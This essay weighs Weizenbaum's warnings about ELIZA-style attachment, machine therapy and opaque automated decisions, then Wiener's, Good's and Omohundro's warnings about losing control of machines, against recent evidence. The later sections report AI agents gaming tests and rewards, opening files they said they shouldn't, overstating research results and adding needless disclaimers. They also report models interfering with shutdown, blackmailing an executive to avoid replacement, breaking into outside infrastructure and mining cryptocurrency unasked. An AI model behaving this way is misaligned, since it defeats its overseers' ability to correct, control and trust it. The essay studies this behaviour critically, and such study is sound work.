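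A script held the keywords and rules for a particular kind of conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. It was a clever choice because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a reason. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption.

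### What he saw in its users

Three reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide that summarises his book. People wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and others believed it had solved the problem of making computers understand language.

Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells the more striking story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew ELIZA was a program because she had seen him create it, but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".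 He meant that people believed the program understood them, not that they were psychotic.

Kenneth Colby disturbed Weizenbaum more than any other therapist. In 1966, Colby, a psychiatrist, wrote with two colleagues that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. In a passage reproduced by Datamuseum.dk, Weizenbaum says he had thought one person could help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the other's experience of them.

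Alan Turing noticed before Weizenbaum how readily people see intelligence in machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes Turing's 1948 remark that playing chess against a machine feels like pitting one's wits "against something alive". Turing added that the impression depends partly on the observer, and that someone who had worked out the machine's rules would lose it. The reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary to ELIZA suggests that Turing was too optimistic about that.

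### Warnings and moral claims

Some of the warnings in Weizenbaum's book described things that were already happening, though people often remember them as predictions. He could already name a therapist who wanted to automate therapy. He also thought institutions were already relying on programs that nobody understood. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", and that people could no longer call a computer's decision right or wrong and had "no basis on which one can challenge" it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a thesis Weizenbaum supervised, quotes the article at length. He deserves credit for seeing these things early, but less than if he had predicted them.

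Weizenbaum made two actual forecasts about speech recognition. The University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, another slide on the book, summarizes them: speech-recognition machines might be too expensive even for a large hospital, and they could monitor telephones.

Weizenbaum also made moral objections. He wrote that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *The Limits of Computation* quotes his conclusion that they "ought not be given such tasks". Accuracy figures could not refute this objection, because he allowed that some decisions might be correct. Elsewhere he argued more cautiously that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. That objection would no longer apply if somebody found a way to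 do so.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who helped develop MYCIN, summarised the book's argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Roughly, Weizenbaum argues that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into words. He concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, those problems. Only the premise about understanding is a claim about machines, and the rest of the argument depends on what dehumanises people.

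### The reviews and his answer

In the most hostile review, McCarthy traced the book to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that it was part of a struggle over academic appointments at MIT, a claim Weizenbaum (1976) called "bizarre and absurd" in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy had also asked, reasonably, what would be wrong with using a machine for therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that brain surgery also "cures" some mental disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he couldn't see how one could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.

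Weizenbaum denied that he had set a limit on machine intelligence. He cited page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain, and page 198, where he rejected impossibility arguments that rest only on present ignorance. But he also wrote that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human concerns. Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes* reproduces the strongest version of this claim, which applies however intelligent computers become. Nobody has proposed a test for this kind of alienness, and a model that gives excellent advice about grief could still be alien in his sense.

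Like McCarthy, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg read Weizenbaum as predicting limits on what computers could do. His review, Lederberg (1976), attributed to Weizenbaum the view that computers would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree. Lederberg was more sympathetic than McCarthy, and he agreed that anyone who deified machines deserved the consequences. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said Lederberg had revised the review partly in response to his comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change anything.

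Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought Weizenbaum's book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh attacks on AI researchers. Buchanan agreed about the tone but focused more on the argument. He argued that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes good, since elections depend on counting anonymous votes. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and Buchanan objected that this would rule out almost any research worth applying. He was most troubled by Weizenbaum's view that some refusals needed no justification, because the public can't judge scientists' decisions without knowing their reasons.

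Buchanan proposed instead that programs be able to show how they had reached an answer, so that a competent manager could overrule them. This was practical, and MYCIN already worked that way.

### Do people still credit programs with understanding?

Weizenbaum's observation also applies to people who have used computers. Jones and Bergen included a version of ELIZA, his program from 1966, in their 2025 Turing test, and people picked it as the human over a real person 23% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so people usually identified the program correctly, but not always.

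This is weaker support than it seems. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, some people decided that ELIZA was human because it seemed too unhelpful to be a modern AI. They took it for an uncooperative person, which is different from feeling understood by it.

In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity to have experiences, and 67% gave it at least some. Those who used it more gave higher ratings. ChatGPT is not a simple program, and nobody can say for certain that these people were wrong, so the survey shows only that the tendency to attribute experiences to computers has not faded with familiarity.

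An MIT experiment published in 2023 came closer to testing Turing's point about the observer. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot about their mental health, after telling them that it had caring motives, no motives or manipulative ones. The chatbot did not differ between the groups. Afterwards, 88% of those who expected it to care said that it did, but only 44% of those who expected it to manipulate them said that it had tried to. People seem more willing to believe that a machine is caring than that it is manipulative, which is roughly what Weizenbaum feared.

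Weizenbaum's secretary has modern counterparts. According to The New Republic, in September 2023 OpenAI's head of safety described having an emotional conversation about stress and work with ChatGPT's new voice mode, and feeling "heard & warm".

### Attachment and distress

Attachment to a program is not harmful in itself, so showing that Weizenbaum was right to be disturbed requires evidence that people end up worse off than they would have been without the program.

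In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported on the largest experiment so far, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who had to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Across all the groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and saw less of other people. But the participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

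Other studies found benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% said without prompting that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had bad experiences had probably stopped using the app.

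In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Many would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them, but these cases don't show how common the problem is.

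Some users' deaths have led to lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied that it was to blame. Neither a complaint nor a settlement is a finding of fact, but the published messages make it hard to argue that these attachments were harmless.

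California responded with a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and every three hours they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. These reminders may not be enough, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private.

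Weizenbaum was right that people would form strong attachments to computers. It is still unclear whether these attachments do more harm than good overall, and the answer probably differs between a lonely adult and a suicidal child.

### Automated therapy

Psychologists still share Colby's hope and have been building therapy chatbots for years. Patients have already turned to chatbots on their own. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Nearly all of them said it had helped.

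The best evidence against Weizenbaum is a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot, published in March 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College. They built Therabot from a language model and trained it on example conversations written for the purpose. The 210 participants were adults with serious symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

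Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Four weeks later, the total declines were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for about six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

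Therabot's results contradict Weizenbaum's view that a helper has to share in the patient's experience, since he could hardly reply that Therabot shared it. Earlier trials had already produced counterexamples, in which self-help books and online courses relieved depression without any helper in the room.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weaker test than comparing it with a human therapist, and people who know they are on a waiting list may put off getting better. The researchers also read the messages, and stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be in danger and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. A company with a million users might not monitor conversations this way. When Jared Moore and colleagues tested commercial therapy chatbots in 2025, they sent a message in which a user mentioned losing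 a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

The trial also does not test the rest of what Weizenbaum told McCarthy. He had already conceded that a treatment could remove symptoms, but held that it could still do too much harm. Nobody has measured whether patients treated by a chatbot come to think of themselves as objects, although the ratings of the bond between patients and chatbot suggest that they did not feel treated as objects.

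Some legislators have sided with him on principle. In August 2025 Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork. The ban applies whether or not the chatbot works, so it is closer to Weizenbaum's moral claim than to his warnings.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

Weizenbaum blamed the loss of responsibility on programs too complex for anyone to understand. A University of St Andrews slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates the point with Deep Blue: a person may know how the program works without knowing why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Evidence against this warning would be that institutions avoid such programs for important decisions, or that people harmed by the programs can easily get mistakes corrected.

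From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, being a foreign national raised the score, and the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. Over the years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay everything they had received. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Officials had also chosen to interpret the law so harshly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

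Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, fits the warning less well because its arithmetic was so simple. Between 2015 and 2019 the government looked for overpaid benefits by dividing a person's annual income by 26 and assuming they had earned that amount every fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The government would assume they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and reporting no income, and would demand money back unless they could find their old payslips.

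The mistake in that calculation was obvious, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging might have no legal basis. The government still raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Rosenberg's thesis helps explain why this still resembles what Weizenbaum described. She argued that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is looking at it and why. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks but baffling to an analyst who has to change it. Robodebt's designers understood it, but the letters it sent did not explain the averaging to the people who had to pay. She also thought that users slip from relying on a system into trusting it without good reason, because checking its output would mean redoing the work themselves.

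The British Post Office scandal fits Weizenbaum's warning about having "no basis on which one can challenge" the machine even more closely. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had no access to that evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts.

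Yet in all three countries, people eventually challenged the computer and won. Judges and inquiries named the officials and companies responsible, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody could be named. Lawmakers have also tried to restore the grounds for a challenge. The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Weizenbaum's warning did not come true as he worded it in 1972, though it was sound if it meant that computers would make injustice harder to contest.

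Buchanan's remedy has had mixed results. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice because people had written them. Language models will also explain an answer on request, but the explanation may have little to do with how they reached it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to choose A even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Lederberg's advice may suit language models better. He expected the most useful programs to grow beyond what their authors had written, and said people should treat each one as an experiment and trust it only after seeing how it performed.

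Statistical models can perform very well. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used about 750,000 New York City bail cases to estimate what would have happened if a model had decided whom to release. The model could have cut pretrial crime by up to 25% without jailing more defendants, or jailed 42% fewer without an increase in crime. These figures come from a simulation, but they suggest that keeping computers out of the courts also harms people. Weizenbaum had considered this possibility and thought it irrelevant, a position that many people who agree with him about the danger would find hard to accept.

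### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost of speech recognition. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser good enough for most purposes, for free, and the next year it offered to run the model for customers at 0.6 cents a minute. At that price, transcribing a million minutes of telephone calls costs $6,000.

Hospitals can afford speech recognition. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The group estimated that the software saved them nearly 16,000 hours over about 2.5 million visits. That is only about 22 seconds a visit, but many of the doctors said they could pay more attention to their patients, which Weizenbaum might have appreciated. Speech recognition also gives deaf people live captions on an ordinary telephone.

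Weizenbaum was right about surveillance. He told McCarthy in 1976 that if speech recognition ever worked, governments and other large organisations would use it for snooping. A newspaper had reported the year before that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, was using computers to sort through nearly all the cables and telexes leaving the country, but not telephone calls. Weizenbaum inferred that only technical limits protected the calls.

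Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which *The Intercept* published in 2015, confirmed Weizenbaum's forecast that governments would use speech recognition to monitor calls. The NSA had for years been turning intercepted calls, including calls in Iraq and Afghanistan, into rough text that its analysts could search. Private companies also sell American prisons software that transcribes inmates' calls and looks for suspicious words. His forecast would have been wrong if agencies had had the technology for decades and not used it. He did not predict that democracies would transcribe all their citizens' calls, and there is no good evidence that any does.

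Weizenbaum's forecasts that speech recognition would remain expensive and that it would be used for surveillance were hard to reconcile, because few organisations could have afforded to listen to anyone with it. As it became cheaper, it became more practical for surveillance and more useful to doctors and deaf people. Lederberg saw this better in 1976, when he wrote that machines which understood speech might make mass wiretapping "irresistible" and might also relieve millions of office workers of transcribing other people's words. Both of his forecasts were good, and he refused to conclude from the first that researchers should stop.

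### Does wide use show that he was wrong?

The slide on speech recognition ends with "Sorry Joe, AI is out there…". This common response to Weizenbaum is fair against his forecast that only governments could pay for speech recognition, because people could not have adopted it so widely if that were true.

The wide use of computers for these purposes doesn't refute Weizenbaum's other claims, because he never said that people would refuse to use them. He expected wide use and thought it would be hard to reverse. Carr (2008), an essay written after Weizenbaum's death, quotes his observation that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure once people have built it in thoroughly enough. People also adopt harmful things all the time, especially when somebody else bears the harm. For example, the Australians who received false debts had not chosen Robodebt.

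What the people affected freely choose is better evidence. When a student who cannot afford a therapist talks to a chatbot every week and says it helps, that is some evidence that it does, even if Weizenbaum would have called the student's belief part of the delusion. He compared machine therapy with therapy from a good human therapist, but many people would otherwise have no therapist.

If researchers had followed Weizenbaum's advice and renounced speech recognition in 1976, there would be less surveillance today, but also no automatic captions or dictation. He could argue that the trade was worth making, but in 1976 he wrongly believed that the technology would have almost no benefits.

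None of the claims in the table has a deadline. The first two describe what Weizenbaum had already seen, and their verdicts are about whether it has continued.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ordinary people credit even simple programs with understanding | Held up | People still do so with chatbots, and ELIZA still passes for human with a minority |
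| Warning | Therapists want to automate therapy | Held up | Psychologists build and test therapy chatbots |
| Warning | Attachment to programs harms people | Undecided | Serious individual cases, but studies also find benefits |
| Claim about machines | Emotional help requires a helper who shares the experience | Failed | Therabot reduced symptoms in 2025 |
| Warning | Patients of a machine will see themselves as objects | Undecided | Nobody has measured it |
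| Warning | Institutions rely on programs they do not understand | Held up | The Dutch benefits model, among others |
| Warning | Nobody is responsible, and nobody can challenge the computer | Failed | Courts and inquiries did both, often years late |
| Forecast | Speech recognition will be too expensive for most users | Failed | Less than a cent a minute by 2023 |
| Warning | Governments will use it to monitor telephones | Held up | The NSA's searchable transcripts |
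| Claim about machines | A computer's intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns | Cannot be scored | He gave no test |
| Moral claim | Computers ought not to be given tasks that need compassion or wisdom | Cannot be scored | He objected even to correct decisions |

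## Did the early warnings about losing control of machines hold up?

Weizenbaum worried mainly about what people would do with computers. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had already warned in 1960 that people might lose control of the machines themselves. His warning and later ones by I. J. Good and Steve Omohundro are the closest precedents for what people now say about AI risk. Each warning includes a mechanism (why a machine might act against its makers' wishes) and an outcome (the harm that would follow). The two need to be judged separately, because a mechanism can work as described without causing a disaster.

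### Wiener's machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the pieces it would gain or lose and how freely the remaining pieces could move. Between games it reviewed its record and looked for weights that fitted its wins better than its losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

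Wiener wrote that learning machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. His example, a checkers program, was weak evidence for this. The programmer could not predict its moves, but he could switch it off, and losing to it did him no harm. Wiener thought a learning machine becomes dangerous when it has the wrong purpose and works too fast for anyone to correct it.

Wiener's example of a machine given the wrong purpose was one built to fight a nuclear war. Its makers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

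A machine's speed matters because people avoid disasters by watching what happens and correcting it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though he could have switched it off at any time. If people can't intervene, Wiener concluded, they had better check beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire".

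He also thought that a machine could not be both completely obedient and completely intelligent, and that as machines improved, the takeover imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming closer. He gave no date, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had lost to the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

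Much of Samuel's reply doesn't address Wiener's argument. Wiener had not said that machines have a will, and the bottle factory in his example does exactly what its owner asked. Searle's later denial that machines can have motives has the same problem. Samuel also concedes what worried Wiener when he allows for "subsidiary" intentions, since a step that nobody examined can do damage even if it follows from a goal that everybody approved.

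Burck (1964) reported a better argument from Samuel in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He reasoned that people would have to understand the process to do that, so they would stay in control. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, made of cells whose connections adjust themselves. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

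Nobody has built such a copy, so those odds remain untested. But neural networks with self-adjusting connections turned out to work without one, and engineers built them before understanding how they would produce their results. Engineers know the training procedure completely but still can't predict how a trained network will behave. That removes Samuel's reason for expecting control to keep pace with ability.

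For a long time Samuel seemed to have won the argument. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener, who died in 1964, had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears were largely unjustified. Samuel's account describes programs that follow hand-written rules well, as most did in 1981, but Wiener's better describes systems that learn. One can still defend Samuel by saying that whatever a network does follows from the training rules people chose, but then no behaviour could count against his claim, and it is no longer reassuring.

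### The letter of the task

Developers train many of today's agents by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. An agent may learn to get the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on difficult assignments in ten categories, most of them with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but just noticing the clue doesn't. Averaged over the categories, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research.

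One of their examples differs from what Wiener expected. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look and that using the submission would misrepresent its own work, and opened the file in the next step. Wiener expected trouble because people would fail to explain their purpose to a machine that would follow instructions literally. This model could state the purpose but acted against it anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw something similar in 2025. It asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a shortcut the model had taken was what the user intended, and o3 said no each time.

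Most of CheatBench's team works at the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, so it is useful that others have found the same behaviour. The rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how often AI systems cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. METR found that o3 cheated in 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7% of runs on a set of mostly software tasks. The model could see how the research tasks were scored, which probably explains most of the gap.

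Some of the tests involve ordinary work. In one of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a customer service model sends its rating link more often to friendly customers. The text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) are closer to Samuel's checkers program. Models often needed several games to find the planted exploit, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

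The companies report the problem too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025, reported that the model wrote code just to pass the tests 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But improvement has been uneven. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less than current ones, even when they found a chance to. They also describe a training run in which Anthropic's agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to add many disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. Anthropic noticed and rolled the run back, so Wiener's first condition held but not his second.

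His second condition has held elsewhere. On 6 May 2010 an American investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs began passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Economists disagree about how much of the fall that program caused. An automatic safeguard at the exchange, not a person, paused trading for five seconds, and prices recovered.

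### Omohundro's chess robot

In Wiener's warning, machines do harm because their purpose is slightly wrong. The American computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a machine with a harmless purpose could do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

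In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its game, so it also has a reason to take some, and its goal includes no concern for who loses out. Omohundro thought barriers would not help much, because an intelligent machine would treat them as more problems to solve.

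He also gave a reason to expect machines to pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money. A system that can improve itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and according to a theorem in economics, a system without them would behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

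Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2014 that this part of the argument was too hasty. People have inconsistent preferences but rarely lose money repeatedly in the same way, so the pressure to become perfectly consistent may be weak. A machine that didn't fully understand its own values might also decide that maximising one measure was too dangerous, since it could permanently lose something it cared about. And many intelligent people turn down power and wealth, which suggests that intelligence doesn't always produce these drives.

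They therefore split the thesis into two claims. They considered it nearly certain that such drives could emerge in an ordinary AI design, but thought the claim that the drives very probably would emerge needed further assumptions. They thought Omohundro's paper worked better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also suggested using it as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, so that designers could explain how their own systems differ from it.

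### Do models resist being switched off?

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models always complied with that instruction.

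Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used a more dramatic scenario that year. A model managed a fictional company's email, where messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

Many researchers think such tests are contrived. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared them to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Researchers in those studies were attached to their animals, read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Lynch's team admitted that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A model trained on a lot of fiction might also match the scenario to a familiar plot and continue it.

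Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested a more specific version of the objection. They suspected that the shutdown experiment gave models two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tried complied every time. The models' earlier resistance still partly fits Omohundro's warning, because his robot also resists shutdown only to finish its task, but a drive that one clear sentence can remove is much weaker than the one he described.

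Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. Resistance usually fell, but some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to, and in the worst case a model did so 97% of the time. The wording made a large difference throughout, and it also strongly affects cheating. When Phan and colleagues reused another team's chess test but replaced the request to beat the best chess algorithms with one to show chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

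Two experiments give no support to the idea that models behave badly only because they know they are being tested. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test cheated at least as much as the others. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Both results depend on what the models wrote about their beliefs, which may not be reliable.

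Good behaviour in a test can also mislead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts an older set of safety tests into text. The tests are small puzzles with a visible score and a hidden one. Models appeared to accept interruption safely, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the puzzle.

Some incidents happened outside any scenario written to provoke them, and they are the best reply to the charge of contrivance. According to Phan and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards broke into research infrastructure and then into a separate company, Hugging Face, partly because of reward gaming. In a December 2025 paper, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used its processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. That looks like Omohundro's drive for resources, although one case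 can't show why the agent did it.

Overall, the evidence supports the 2014 assessment. Self-protective behaviour can appear in systems that nobody designed to protect themselves, but it varies so much between models and instructions that Omohundro's stronger claim is still unsettled.

### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued why people might quickly lose control of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing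 we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people usually omit Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was hopeful in 1965, when his opening sentence declared that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he wrote, in biographical notes that Barrat later obtained, that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. The forecast failed, and people survived without such a machine. He was more perceptive about how it would be built, since he expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry.

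Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can improve its successor need not cause an explosion. He assumed that research would speed up faster than improvements got harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third 6.75, and so on. The total never exceeds 48 months, however many improvements there are, so progress explodes until something else limits it. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though machines do the designing.

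Machines do now help to design their successors. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Measuring the effect on whole projects is harder. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed in about half. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The result soon went out of date. When METR tried again with newer tools, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI. The margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no effect, and METR distrusted the figure because many programmers didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

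By late 2026 AI was doing much more of the research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. These are the company's own estimates, and they measure the share of tasks completed, not how much faster research became. If AI makes 60% of a project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast.

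Coming up with new ideas seems to be harder for AI than carrying out assigned tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The first step Good described has begun, with people still directing it, but nobody has shown that the intervals between improvements will keep shrinking.

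### Why the outcomes are undecided

None of the catastrophes has happened. No machine has taken power from people, no country has lost a war because its machine pursued a winning score, and there has been no intelligence explosion.

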